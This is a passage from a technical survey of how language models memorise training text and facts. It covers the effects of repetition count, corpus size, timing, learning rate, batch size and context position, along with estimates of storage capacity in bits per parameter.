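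The same number of copies led to less memorisation in the larger corpus on nearly every test, an effect Wei and colleagues call dilution. A text with 256 copies appeared about every 190 steps in the shorter run and every 930 steps in the longer one. Its share of the corpus was also a fifth as large in the longer run. Bordt and colleagues had found the same effect for benchmark questions, and Hubble extends the finding to books and personal details.

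Larger models needed fewer copies of a text to memorise it. The texts were passages from little-read books. The table shows the chance that a model trained on 500 billion tokens assigns a lower average loss to a randomly chosen inserted text than to one it never trained on. Random guessing would give 0.50.

| Copies | Passages, 1B | Passages, 8B | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
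| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For passages, the larger model reached the same score with 16 copies as the smaller one did with 64. The figures for biographies are similar, so eight times the parameters had about the same effect as four times the copies. Both models used the same batch size and a peak learning rate of 0.0004, which makes this comparison less confounded than most, although that rate may be relatively high for the larger model.

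A difference in loss appears well before a model can recite a text. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wikipedia passages showed a clear difference in loss after 4 copies and a clear difference in exact recitation only after 16. A single copy raised some models' accuracy on three of the inserted tests.

Hubble also helps explain why released models can reproduce famous books. Wei and colleagues inserted passages from Project Gutenberg books with more than 5,000 downloads and from books with fewer than 100. When the passages were inserted equally often, the 1-billion-parameter model memorised both kinds about equally, and the 8-billion-parameter model did only slightly better on the popular books. If this also holds for larger models, they memorise famous books better mainly because the training data contains more copies of them.

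Paraphrases sometimes teach a model facts better than identical copies do. When Wei and colleagues replaced the repeated biographies with paraphrases, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy at picking a missing detail, given the rest of the biography, fell from 100% to 89%. But when it had only the person's name, the model picked details more accurately after many paraphrases than after the same number of identical copies. Models A and B in the ferry example differ in the same way.

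### Early and late copies

In six further runs, each training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues inserted all the copies within a single half or quarter of training. Texts inserted only in the first quarter left no measurable memorisation in the final model. Texts inserted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread over the whole run. Across checkpoints from the quarter-length insertions, memorisation rose while copies were being inserted and declined afterwards, even for texts with 256 copies.

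In all these runs, the learning rate fell from 0.0004 to 0.00004, so early and late copies differed in learning rate as well as recency. The table applies the weight decay formula to an update in the middle of each quarter to show which way the difference in learning rate would push the results. It uses Hubble's weight decay of 0.1 and ignores the warm-up. The last column is the learning rate multiplied by the fraction of the update that remains, divided by the same product for the last quarter.

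| Quarter | Learning rate | Fraction remaining at the end | Relative size at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.00039 | 0.44 | 3.3 |
| Second | 0.00029 | 0.67 | 3.7 |
| Third | 0.00015 | 0.87 | 2.5 |
| Last | 0.00005 | 0.97 | 1.0 |

Late texts were memorised best in the experiment, although by this arithmetic they should have been memorised least. The smaller steps taken on late copies therefore can't explain their advantage. Training on other text probably overwrote the early copies, while the low learning rate limited how much the remaining training could overwrite the late ones. The model was also better trained by then and may have memorised late copies more easily, as Huang and colleagues' better-trained checkpoints did. The timing runs can't show how much each of these effects contributed.

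A fine-tuning experiment at OpenAI separates timing from the learning rate more clearly. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, added 64 invented records to a collection of bank customers' questions. Each record linked a customer's name to a random four-digit code, and each appeared eight times. After training a 20-billion-parameter model, they hid the code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them. The score for a true code at rank r is

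$$\text{score} = \log_2 10{,}000 - \log_2 r$$

The score is 13.29 if the true code ranks first. A model that had learned nothing would have a median score of about 1. The table gives the median scores, with the ranks in brackets.

| Position of the eight copies | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 3.68 (780th) | 8.76 (23rd) |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 (23rd) | 8.16 (35th) |
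| Last fifth | 13.29 (1st) | 1.32 (about 4,000th) |

Later copies had much more effect than earlier ones at a constant learning rate, but with a falling rate, copies in the last fifth of training had almost none. The two columns used training settings chosen separately for good performance on the task, so they may differ in more than the schedule. Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained four models that read screenshots, using the same peak rate and warm-up for both schedules. Placing copies later again helped at a constant rate and hurt at a falling one, in all four models and every repetition.

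Hubble's learning rate also fell, yet late copies were remembered best. One possible reason is that the rate didn't fall as far. It averaged about 14% of its peak over the last quarter of training, whereas a rate that follows the same kind of curve down to zero averages about 3% over the last fifth. The length of training matters too. Texts from Hubble's first quarter were followed by at least 36,000 steps of other training, whereas the entire fine-tuning run on bank questions took 313 steps. Late copies therefore have an advantage when training is long enough for the model to forget early ones and the final learning rate is still high enough for it to learn from late ones.

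These results qualify the early finding that a sequence's place in Pythia's training order did not affect its chance of being memorised. *Position* (2026), a paper on the need to study how models change during training, reports that later work with better methods found that order does matter.

### Long passages from books

In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Yixuan Xu and colleagues inserted much longer texts. They trained models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, 2% of which came from Project Gutenberg books. They randomly chose 500 passages for each of several repetition counts from 1 to 128. Each passage was 8,192 tokens long and exactly filled the context window, the most text a model can process at once.

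They gave the models 500 tokens of a passage and used ROUGE-L to compare the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original continuation. ROUGE-L is the length of the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, divided by the length of the original. Unrelated passages score about 0.18. The second measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which roughly corresponds to the number of equally likely options for the next token.

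| Copies | ROUGE-L, 1B | ROUGE-L, 8B | Perplexity, 1B | Perplexity, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 26.0 | 16.1 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| 64 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| 128 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

Training on eight copies of a passage made the 8-billion-parameter model assign a much higher probability to the true text but hardly changed what it generated. With more copies, recitation improved sharply, because one wrong token can make the rest of a continuation differ from the original. After 128 copies, when given only the first 50 tokens of each passage, the model reproduced the next 8,000 without a mistake for 248 of the 500 passages.

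Xu and colleagues estimate that the smallest model needed about 64 exposures for substantial recitation, the middle one about 32 and the largest about 16. As in Hubble, eight times the parameters had about the same effect as four times the copies. They extrapolate that a 70-billion-parameter model might need only two or three exposures, but this is speculative. The exposure counts they tested double at each step, so each threshold could be wrong by a factor of nearly two. The largest model also had a lower learning rate and ten times the weight decay of the others.

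### Position in the context window

The models recited a passage best when prompted with its opening, which had always stood at the start of the context window in training. Recitation dropped sharply when Xu and colleagues started the prompt even a few dozen tokens into the passage, and longer prompts only partly made up for this. When the prompt began at the start of the passage, however, the two smaller models did best with only about 50 tokens. Carlini and colleagues' finding that longer prompts extract more text therefore doesn't hold in every setting.

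Xu and colleagues then tested whether developers could use this to prevent recitation. They replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each passage with other text that varied from copy to copy, so that the repeated part always began deep in the context window. Even after training on 128 copies, both the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter models scored 0.18 on ROUGE-L, the same as for unrelated text.

Moving the repeated text prevented recitation but did not stop the model from learning from it. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the text's perplexity fell from 82 after one copy to 3.6 after 128. A perplexity of 3.6 means a typical probability of 0.28 per token, so the chance of producing 50 correct tokens in a row would be about one in 10<sup>28</sup>. With the usual layout, the perplexity was 1.01, which gives a chance of more than one in two. Other prompts might still bring out more of the moved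 text.

Where a text starts in the context window also affects how far the thresholds apply to ordinary corpora. Xu and colleagues' copies always started at the same point, whereas Hubble's started wherever there was a gap between documents. A web page copied across many sites will usually start at a different point each time, so a model may need more copies to memorise it.

### Larger batches and fewer steps

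In Xu and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models, increasing the batch size from about half a million to 2 million tokens increased recitation, raising ROUGE-L by up to 0.15. Larger batches had the opposite effect in Huang and colleagues' single-exposure test. The two tests differ in what they hold constant. After a single exposure, a larger batch gives the new text less weight. With a fixed amount of training text, larger batches also mean fewer steps (42,501 with the largest batches, compared with 170,005 with the smallest), so other text has fewer chances to overwrite what the model has stored.

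Weight decay can explain little of this. It was only 0.01 in these models, and by the formula even an update from the start of training would have kept about 76% of its size in the longest run and 93% in the shortest. The models trained with the largest batches memorised more even though they were worse at predicting new text, with a perplexity of 22.9 against 18.7. The link between quality and memorisation in Huang and colleagues' checkpoints therefore does not hold across all training settings. Developers often raise the learning rate along with the batch size, which could change the result.

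### When the number of copies is misleading

An inserted text may also appear elsewhere in the corpus. *Apertus* (2025) describes a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, including Gutenberg texts inserted at known frequencies. The model was trained with Goldfish Loss, which leaves some tokens out of the loss to prevent the model from learning a passage in full. The model still closely reproduced 22 of 10,672 test sequences, all from canonical works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution, which also appear many times on the web. Goldfish Loss uses the preceding 50 tokens to decide whether to leave out a token, so it leaves out different tokens when a copy has different line breaks, and the model can learn the whole passage from several such copies.

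Inserting one test question can also help a model answer a similar one that was left out. In one of Hubble's test sets, models trained with the insertions correctly answered more than half of the questions that had not been inserted. Wei and colleagues found that many of these shared a first sentence with questions that had been inserted, and concluded that the set could not be used to study dilution.

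Even unrelated inserted texts may interact. Wei and colleagues tested this by training models with only one category of inserted text, such as biographies, and found almost the same results as with all the categories together. But this test can't rule out interactions within a category. In the fine-tuning experiments of Schwarzschild and colleagues, codes that appeared four times had a median score of 3.36 when all the codes appeared four times. When other codes appeared more often, four copies gave the maximum score of 13.29. The frequent codes may have taught the model to link names with codes in general, which would make the rare ones easier to learn. A threshold measured with a mixture of counts may therefore be too low for a text that appears alone.

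Repetition may also have almost no effect if the model never has to rely on memory. When the customer's question contained the code during training, the model learned to copy it from there. Even after training on 64 copies of the text, it ranked the true code little better than chance when tested with the code hidden. When the training question left out the code, 16 copies were enough for the maximum score.

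### Count, share of the corpus and recency

Within a single run, where all texts have their copies spread evenly, count and share rank them identically, and both predict memorisation well. They come apart when the size of the corpus changes. A simple model shows when each should work better. Suppose that every exposure adds the same gain g, and that after s further steps a fraction e<sup>−s/τ</sup> of it remains, so that a larger τ means slower forgetting. If n copies are spread evenly over T steps, the amount left at the end is roughly

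$$R \approx g\,\tau\,\frac{n}{T}\left(1 - e^{-T/\tau}\right)$$

If forgetting is slow compared with the length of the run, this is close to gn, so only the number of copies matters. If forgetting is fast, it is close to gτn/T, so the number of copies per step matters, which for a given batch size is proportional to the text's share of the corpus.

If τ is assumed to be 20,000 steps, 256 copies would leave the equivalent of 97 fresh exposures at the end of Hubble's shorter run and 21 at the end of its longer one. This 4.5-fold difference is nearly as large as the fivefold difference in the copies' share of the training data. In the shorter run, the copies would leave the equivalent of 193 fresh exposures if they all fell in the last quarter, and 32 if they all fell in the first. Real forgetting is less regular, and the gain from each exposure depends on the learning rate and the stage of training,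 but the order of these estimates matches Hubble's timing results.

Share is therefore a better guide than count for comparing corpora of different sizes. In a long run, recency can matter more than either, since 256 copies in the first quarter left no measurable memorisation in Hubble's smaller model. Larger models forget more slowly, so count should matter more for them and recency less. Hubble can test count against share fairly directly, because the share of 64 copies in 500 billion tokens is 80% of that of 16 copies in 100 billion. The 64 copies would lead to slightly less memorisation than the 16 if only share mattered, and to much more if only count mattered.

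## Following a newly inserted fact through training

The estimates above assume values for how much one exposure adds and how fast that gain fades. Chang and colleagues measured both for facts by testing models after every training step. They resumed training OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and inserted their 120 passages about invented things into ordinary training text. Forty passages appeared once, forty appeared ten times in identical wording, and forty ten times in different wordings. Repeats came 100 steps apart, and the models then trained for another 1,500 steps without the passages.

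Each passage had 15 test sentences ending in key words. Five were copied from the passage to test verbatim memorisation. To test factual memorisation, another five reworded the passage and the last five combined several statements from it.

### The gain from an exposure and the share that remains

Chang and colleagues call the gain from one exposure its effectivity:

$$\mathcal{E}(q,i) = \ell(q;\theta_{\text{peak},i}) - \ell(q;\theta_{\text{before},i})$$

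Here ℓ(q; θ) is the log probability that a model with parameters θ gives to the key words of test sentence q. The two sets of parameters are those just before the i-th exposure and those at the best point in the fifty steps after it. Retainability is the share of the total gain that remains s steps after the peak that follows the last exposure:

$$\mathcal{R}(q,s) = \frac{\ell(q;\theta_{\text{last peak}+s}) - \ell(q;\theta_{\text{start}})}{\ell(q;\theta_{\text{last peak}}) - \ell(q;\theta_{\text{start}})}$$

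Suppose that one exposure to the ferry notice raises the probability of "Pier 4" from 0.001 to 0.0015. Effectivity is then ln 1.5, or 0.41. If further exposures raise the probability to 0.01 and it later falls to 0.003, retainability is ln 3 / ln 10, or 48%.

In the experiment, each exposure raised the probability of the key words, and that probability then fell until the next exposure. The gain was largest for copied sentences and smallest for sentences that combined several statements. A passage's first exposure added the most, and each later one added roughly the same amount.

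Gains were larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, even when both started from the middle checkpoint at the same learning rate. Gains did not grow at later checkpoints, even when every checkpoint was trained at the same constant learning rate. This matters because OLMo's learning rate normally falls during training, which could have hidden an improvement. Chang and colleagues therefore suggest that long training helps mainly because the model encounters more facts more often, not because it learns more from each exposure.

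### How fast a fact fades

Retainability fell in a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but the line they fitted is logarithmic:

$$\mathcal{R}(s) \approx a\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\tau}{s}\right)$$

The decay constant a is the share of the original gain lost each time s grows tenfold, and τ is the number of steps after which none of the gain remains. For copied sentences at the larger model's middle checkpoint, a was 0.25 after identical repeats and 0.21 after paraphrases.

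The paper does not state the base of the logarithm, but its results fit base 10. The zero point for identical repeats is 11.02 log tokens, which in base 10 is 105 billion tokens, or about 25,000 steps of 4.19 million tokens each. With natural logarithms, the zero point would be 61,000 tokens, less than 2% of one batch, which is impossible because the researchers still measured a gain hundreds of steps later. The slope also fits base 10, since the line then reaches 100% about two and a half steps after the peak.

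The table shows the shares that the fitted lines give. Only the rows up to 1,500 steps lie within the measured range.

| Steps since the last peak | Identical repeats | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 79% |
| 100 | 60% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 37% |
| 1,500 | 31% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 16% |
| 25,000 | 0% | 7% |

The smaller model retained less. At its middle checkpoint, the fitted line for identical repeats gives 23% after 1,000 steps and reaches zero after 40 billion tokens. The smaller model's normal learning rate at that stage was higher than the larger model's, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

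### When exposures are too far apart

If a fact appears every s steps and each exposure adds g to its log probability, the gain just after the n-th exposure is g plus whatever remains of the earlier total:

$$G_n = g + \mathcal{R}(s)\,G_{n-1} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{g}{1-\mathcal{R}(s)}$$

In the earlier "Pier 4" example, the probability starts at 0.001, with g = 0.41 and the line for identical repeats. With an exposure every 100 steps, the peak probability climbs towards 0.0028. With an exposure every 1,000 steps it climbs towards 0.0019, and with an exposure every 10,000 steps it barely rises above the 0.0015 that a single exposure gives. Once the interval reaches τ, R(s) is zero, so each exposure lifts the probability from 0.001 to 0.0015 and the whole gain is lost before the next one, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues call this interval the learnability threshold.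 It is about 25,000 steps for this model, so a fact would need at least 14 evenly spaced exposures in 1.5 trillion tokens.

The model may not learn the fact even with a shorter interval, and in this example "Pier 4" never becomes a likely answer. However, the calculation assumes that every exposure restarts the forgetting of the whole accumulated gain. If each gain fades on its own schedule instead, ten exposures 100 steps apart add up to 5.0 times the gain from a single exposure, rather than 2.5 times, and the total keeps growing for much longer. The threshold is the same under both assumptions. The fitted line covers only the period after the last exposure, so it doesn't show which assumption is better.

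It is doubtful that a sharp threshold exists. The zero point lies about 17 times beyond the measured steps and results from fitting a straight line, which must reach zero somewhere. A true power law that matches the line at 100 and 1,500 steps would leave about 15% of the gain at 25,000 steps and would never reach zero. The estimates also range from 72 billion to more than 1.1 trillion tokens across the larger model's checkpoints, test types and repetition conditions. Chang and colleagues warn that the real threshold probably varies from fact to fact, depending for instance on how many related or conflicting statements the corpus contains.

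It is safer to conclude that models learn little from repeated exposures to a fact when those exposures are widely spaced. This would help explain why models correctly answer so few questions about rare facts, but it does not establish a minimum frequency below which models cannot learn a fact.

### The learning rate control

In the main experiment, the larger model forgot identical repeats more slowly at the last checkpoint. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate, which had fallen from 0.00028 at the first checkpoint to 0.0001 at the last. When they trained all three checkpoints at the same constant rate of about 0.0002, the slower forgetting disappeared. The table gives the decay constants for copied sentences.

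| Training conditions | 170 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens | 1.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal batch, each checkpoint's own rate | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Small batch, same constant rate | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Small batch, each checkpoint's own rate | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

In this control, Chang and colleagues also cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 to save computation. The last row, from a separate experiment on batch size, shows no late slowdown either, although the learning rates there differed as much as in the main experiment, so the smaller batch alone may have removed the slowdown.

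A lower learning rate probably slows the forgetting of facts, since it reduces both weight decay and the size of the steps taken on other text, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. In the two small-batch rows, forgetting was faster with the constant rate than with the model's own rate at both the first and last checkpoints. This was expected at the last checkpoint, where the constant rate was about twice the model's own, but at the first checkpoint the constant rate was the lower of the two. The optimiser also kept its saved state in one set of runs and started afresh in the other, which may have affected both comparisons.

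The control is more convincing on whether later checkpoints gain more per exposure under equal conditions, because all three checkpoints had the same learning rate and batch size.

### Identical repeats and paraphrases

Identical repeats produced larger gains than paraphrases at first, even on reworded sentences, but by 1,000 steps after the last exposure the results were similar. Paraphrases also nearly eliminated the gap between copied and reworded sentences. With identical repeats, a model gets better at the original wording faster than at the fact itself, which could produce something like Model A in the ferry example.

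The difference in forgetting is less consistent. At the smaller model's middle checkpoint, the decay constant for copied sentences was 0.24 after identical repeats and 0.26 after paraphrases, the reverse of the larger model's result. With the small batch, the larger model's constant was 0.31 in both conditions. Chang and colleagues also used different passages for the two conditions, so some of the 0.04 difference could come from the passages.

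One possible reason that identical text is forgotten faster is that a memory of one exact wording is easier to disturb. Eichin and colleagues found that, in Pythia, training on other text raised the loss on recited sequences, and that this loss was more sensitive to small parameter changes than the loss on other sequences. However, the recited sequences were already common in Pythia's corpus, so they are only loosely comparable to ten copies of a new passage.

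The wording of later training text can matter more than the wording of the original fact. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on twenty invented facts, one after another. When they trained every fact by repeating one statement in two formats, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts at the end of training. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, it correctly answered 46%.

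They then varied the training of one original fact and of the ten facts after it separately:

| Training of the original fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varied examples did not make the original fact last longer, but training on later facts damaged it far more when that training was repetitive, perhaps partly because repeating one sentence moved the parameters further. This effect can't explain the difference that Chang and colleagues found, because the same text followed the last exposure in both conditions.

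The fine-tuning experiment also shows that a model can answer fewer questions about a fact correctly without having lost the fact. For facts on which the model failed every question, the log probability of the original statement still kept a median of 69% of its gain. Most wrong answers contained something from a fact taught later.

### Later checkpoints and verbatim recall

Huang and colleagues found that later Pythia checkpoints recited longer stretches of newly inserted text. This is compatible with the finding that gains per exposure do not grow, because recitation depends on the probability a model reaches, while effectivity depends only on the change. Suppose one exposure doubles a token's probability, from 0.2 to 0.4 at an early checkpoint and from 0.4 to 0.8 at a late one. The gain in log probability is the same, but only the late model is certain to choose the token in greedy decoding.

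The two studies also cover different parts of training. Huang and colleagues used checkpoints trained on about 2 billion, 21 billion and 168 billion tokens, so their last checkpoint is at roughly the same point in training as Chang and colleagues' first. A model's ability to learn from an exposure could improve early and then level off. Chang and colleagues' smaller model behaved erratically at its earliest checkpoint, and they suggest that a model may need a certain amount of training before it can acquire facts stably.

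Some evidence suggests that learning from new text becomes harder later in pretraining. In *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained OLMo checkpoints on biomedical abstracts and inserted a slightly modified set of the same invented passages, each ten times. Later checkpoints improved less on the invented facts across the batch sizes and learning rates tested. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining gave the best final scores.

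These results are compatible with the flat gains found by Chang and colleagues. Kim and colleagues compared scores before and after the whole training run, so forgetting between exposures lowered their measure of learning. They also trained the models on a new kind of text, and their main learning rate of 0.0004 was about four times the rate the larger OLMo had reached by 1.5 trillion tokens. These changes may disturb a late checkpoint more than continued pretraining does.

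Kim and colleagues propose that models rely on fewer and fewer internal memory components as pretraining goes on, and keep overwriting them. When they made the final model's inactive components more active, the model learned more of the invented facts and lost less of its general ability. It still did worse than a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining, so their proposal can be only part of the explanation.

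### What batch size changes

With larger batches, a model recites a shorter stretch of a passage after seeing it once, because each passage has less weight in the update. Over a full training run, however, larger batches increase recitation, because there are fewer steps in which other text can overwrite the passage. Chang and colleagues measured the two effects separately.

| Study | Measurement | Effect of larger batches |
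|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Immediate gain in log probability | Smaller gain |
| Huang and colleagues | Longest recited stretch after one exposure | Shorter stretch |
| Chang and colleagues | Share of the gain kept during later training | Larger share |
| *Positional Fragility in LLMs* | Recitation after a full run with the same number of tokens | More recitation |

Suppose a fact appears every 300 million tokens. With 2,048 sequences per batch, the exposures are about 72 steps apart, and by the fitted line for copied sentences and identical repeats, 64% of the gain from one exposure remains at the next. With 128 sequences per batch, the exposures are about 1,140 steps apart and 30% remains. The smaller batch would need to produce more than twice the immediate gain for as much to remain. This fits the finding in *Positional Fragility in LLMs* that larger batches increase recitation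 most for heavily repeated passages, where retention between copies should matter most.

Chang and colleagues report that the smaller batch made the learnability threshold dozens of times shorter, measured in tokens. At the middle checkpoint, the threshold for identical repeats fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion, a factor of 37. Measured in training steps, it fell from about 25,000 to 10,750, a factor of only 2.3. The rest of the difference is because each small batch contains a sixteenth as many tokens. They also kept the learning rate unchanged when they reduced the batch. A developer following the square-root rule described earlier would have cut the rate to a quarter, which would probably have reduced both the immediate gain and the forgetting.

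### The plateau before recall

Chang and colleagues' models had already learned to recall facts in general. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied how that ability arises. They trained small models from scratch, mostly with 44 million parameters, on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. Each attribute had 25 sentence patterns. For each person, the researchers kept five patterns per attribute out of training, so a model had to recall the attribute in wording it had never seen used for that person.

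Learning went through three phases. The models quickly learned which values were common, for instance which cities exist as birthplaces. Their loss then plateaued at the level of an ideal model that knows these overall frequencies but nothing about any individual. They began to link people to their attributes only after this plateau. Zucchet and colleagues saw the same phases across the learning rates, weight decay settings, batch sizes and model sizes they tried.

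The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people. Since each person appears half as often when the population doubles, this suggests that recall begins after a roughly fixed number of exposures per person. Attention is the part of a model that determines how much each earlier token influences the next prediction, and during the plateau the person's name gained influence over the prediction of the attribute. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed the plateau, the new model learned without a plateau.

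Uneven frequencies shortened this phase. Zucchet and colleagues made the i-th most common person appear with a probability proportional to

$$p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

so that α = 0 gives everyone the same frequency and a larger α favours a few people. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the size of the population. Frequent people let the model develop recall sooner, and it could then use that ability for everyone else. But rare people paid for this with fewer exposures. With 64,000 people and α = 0.7, the rarest person gets only about 31% as many exposures as under equal frequencies. More uneven data gave the best final results when training was short or the population large, because the plateau then took up more of the run.

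Zucchet and colleagues got better results by changing the distribution during training than with any fixed distribution. They trained the model first on facts about a small group of people, which shortened the plateau, and then on the whole population equally. How well a model learns a rare fact therefore depends on the frequency of other facts as well as its own frequency. Schwarzschild and colleagues' bank codes may be another example, because four copies of a code were enough for the maximum score only when other codes appeared more often.

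## Training on artificial data to measure storage capacity

Artificial data can also show how much a model is able to store in total. Researchers measure this capacity in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so picking one city out of 200 equally likely ones takes log<sub>2</sub> 200, or 7.6 bits. If a model gives the right city a probability p, it has stored

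$$\text{stored bits} = \log_2\frac{p}{1/200} = \log_2(200\,p)$$

This comes to 7.6 bits if the model is certain, 6.6 if p is 0.5, and nothing if p is still 0.005.

With natural text, nobody knows what probability a model would give the right answer without having memorised it, because the model can guess some of the text from general knowledge. If researchers choose the answers at random, they know exactly how well a model could guess, and skill with language doesn't improve those guesses. Random data also stops a designer from building the facts into the model's architecture. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that this is possible with any fixed set of facts, and that the model would then need no adjustable parameters to store them.

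### Two bits per parameter

In *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 0.5 billion parameters on biographies of up to 10 million invented people. Each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun are random, which makes about 2.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> possible combinations, or 47.6 bits per person. The names come from a pool of 160 million, so the model must also store which of them occur. With N people and P parameters, the number of bits per parameter is

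$$R = \frac{N}{P}\left(\log_2\frac{N_0}{e^{\ell_{\text{name}}}} + \log_2\frac{S_0}{e^{\ell_{\text{value}}}}\right)$$

N<sub>0</sub> is the number of possible names, S<sub>0</sub> is the number of possible combinations, and the two ℓ terms are the model's average losses on a whole name and on all of a person's details. The formula leaves out the loss on the rest of the biography, since its stock phrases contain no information about the person.

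After 1,000 exposures to each person, models of all sizes stored at least 2 bits per parameter if they had enough people to learn about, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, the peak was at least 1 bit per parameter. The table applies these figures to a model with one billion parameters, twice the size of the largest one tested.

| | 1,000 exposures | 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Bits stored | 2 billion (250 megabytes) | 1 billion (125 megabytes) |
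| People, at about 50 bits each | 40 million | 20 million |
| Biographies processed in training | 40 billion | 2 billion |

The model that gets 1,000 exposures stores twice as much but needs 20 times as much training.

This is mostly factual memorisation. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, the models could answer questions about the other half nearly as well as they could complete the biographies, though models filled to capacity did somewhat worse. The wording of the biographies changed with each exposure. When it stayed the same instead, capacity was slightly lower, because the models also stored the sentence structures.

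For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, storage capacity depends mainly on the total number of parameters. An ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter as one that used 8.8% of its parameters for each token after 1,000 exposures, and 1.5 times as much after 100.

The learning rate had little effect on the final result after 1,000 exposures, but the models needed a carefully tuned rate when they had only 100. So for this kind of data, the learning rate seems to affect how quickly a model stores information more than how much it can store. Allen-Zhu and Li do not say how much a badly chosen rate would reduce capacity.

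### Random strings and full models

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used data with no sentences at all. Their strings consist of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token therefore carries 11 bits and a string 704. For n strings, the amount stored is

$$\text{stored bits} = 704\,n - \text{the model's total loss on the strings, in bits}$$

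In one study, researchers trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of strings. The amount of information each model stored rose with the size of the set until it reached a ceiling, which the researchers took as the model's capacity. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the precision increased it by only 9%.

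For example, a model with 6.86 million parameters had a capacity of 25.1 million bits, enough to store about 35,700 whole strings. If the same model trains on a million strings, it still stores about 25.1 million bits, but that is an average of only 25 of the 704 bits in each string, too few to reproduce a typical one.

On web text, a model can also lower its loss by learning general patterns. The loss on new text rose as the training set grew towards the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the set exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that cannot store each text separately has to rely on what the texts have in common. Given 32 tokens of context, models trained on very small sets could reproduce every training sequence. Models trained on very large sets reproduced training sequences no more often than unseen ones, so guessing explains their remaining successes. The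 researchers had removed all duplicates, so this result does not apply to text with many copies.

### Why the estimates differ

The experiments that produced the estimates of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter gave models different tasks and very different amounts of training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual capacity to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models, nevertheless describes the later figure as a refinement of the earlier one.

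Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings in each batch. If a set were just large enough to fill the 6.86-million-parameter model, each string would appear about 57,000 times during training, compared with at most 1,000 times for each invented person. Fewer exposures also lowered the total in this setup. In a check on one model, sets of 4 million and 8 million strings, with about 500 and 250 exposures per string, reached only about 80% and 55% of the ceiling.

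To store the biographies, the model must also learn the sentence patterns and connect each name to its details in any wording. This takes up parameters but isn't included in the count of bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels instead of random strings and found 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter. The type of data, or some other difference in the training, can therefore change the estimate more than fourfold.

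Numerical precision probably matters little. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their trained models' parameters to 8-bit numbers without losing capacity, although rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. All these figures are minimums, since better training might store more in the same model. The finding that capacity grows in proportion to model size is more reliable than any single estimate of bits per parameter.

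### Capacity for real facts

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, also found that capacity grows linearly with model size, using real facts. Their main source was a table of companies with details such as founding date and legal representative. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could be trained on and still get at least 95% right. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, correctly predicted the capacity of a model eight times as large.

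Capacity C rose quickly with the number of passes E through the facts, then levelled off at about 1,000:

$$C = C^{*} - a\,e^{-bE}$$

C\* is the final capacity, and a and b are constants. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models could hardly memorise any set of facts accurately. The 95% rule makes this threshold look more abrupt than a count of bits would, because a model that gets 90% of a set right scores zero for that set.

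Lu and colleagues estimate that a model would need a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data to memorise all 15 billion facts in Wikidata, a public database. That is about 67 parameters per fact. The estimate extrapolates their linear fit to a model about 2,000 times larger than the largest they trained, which had 0.5 billion parameters.

A model may also store the same fact more than once. Learning both "company X has registration number Y" and "registration number Y belongs to company X" took about as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. But models could save space on closely related details in the same format, such as a company's type and the code for that type.

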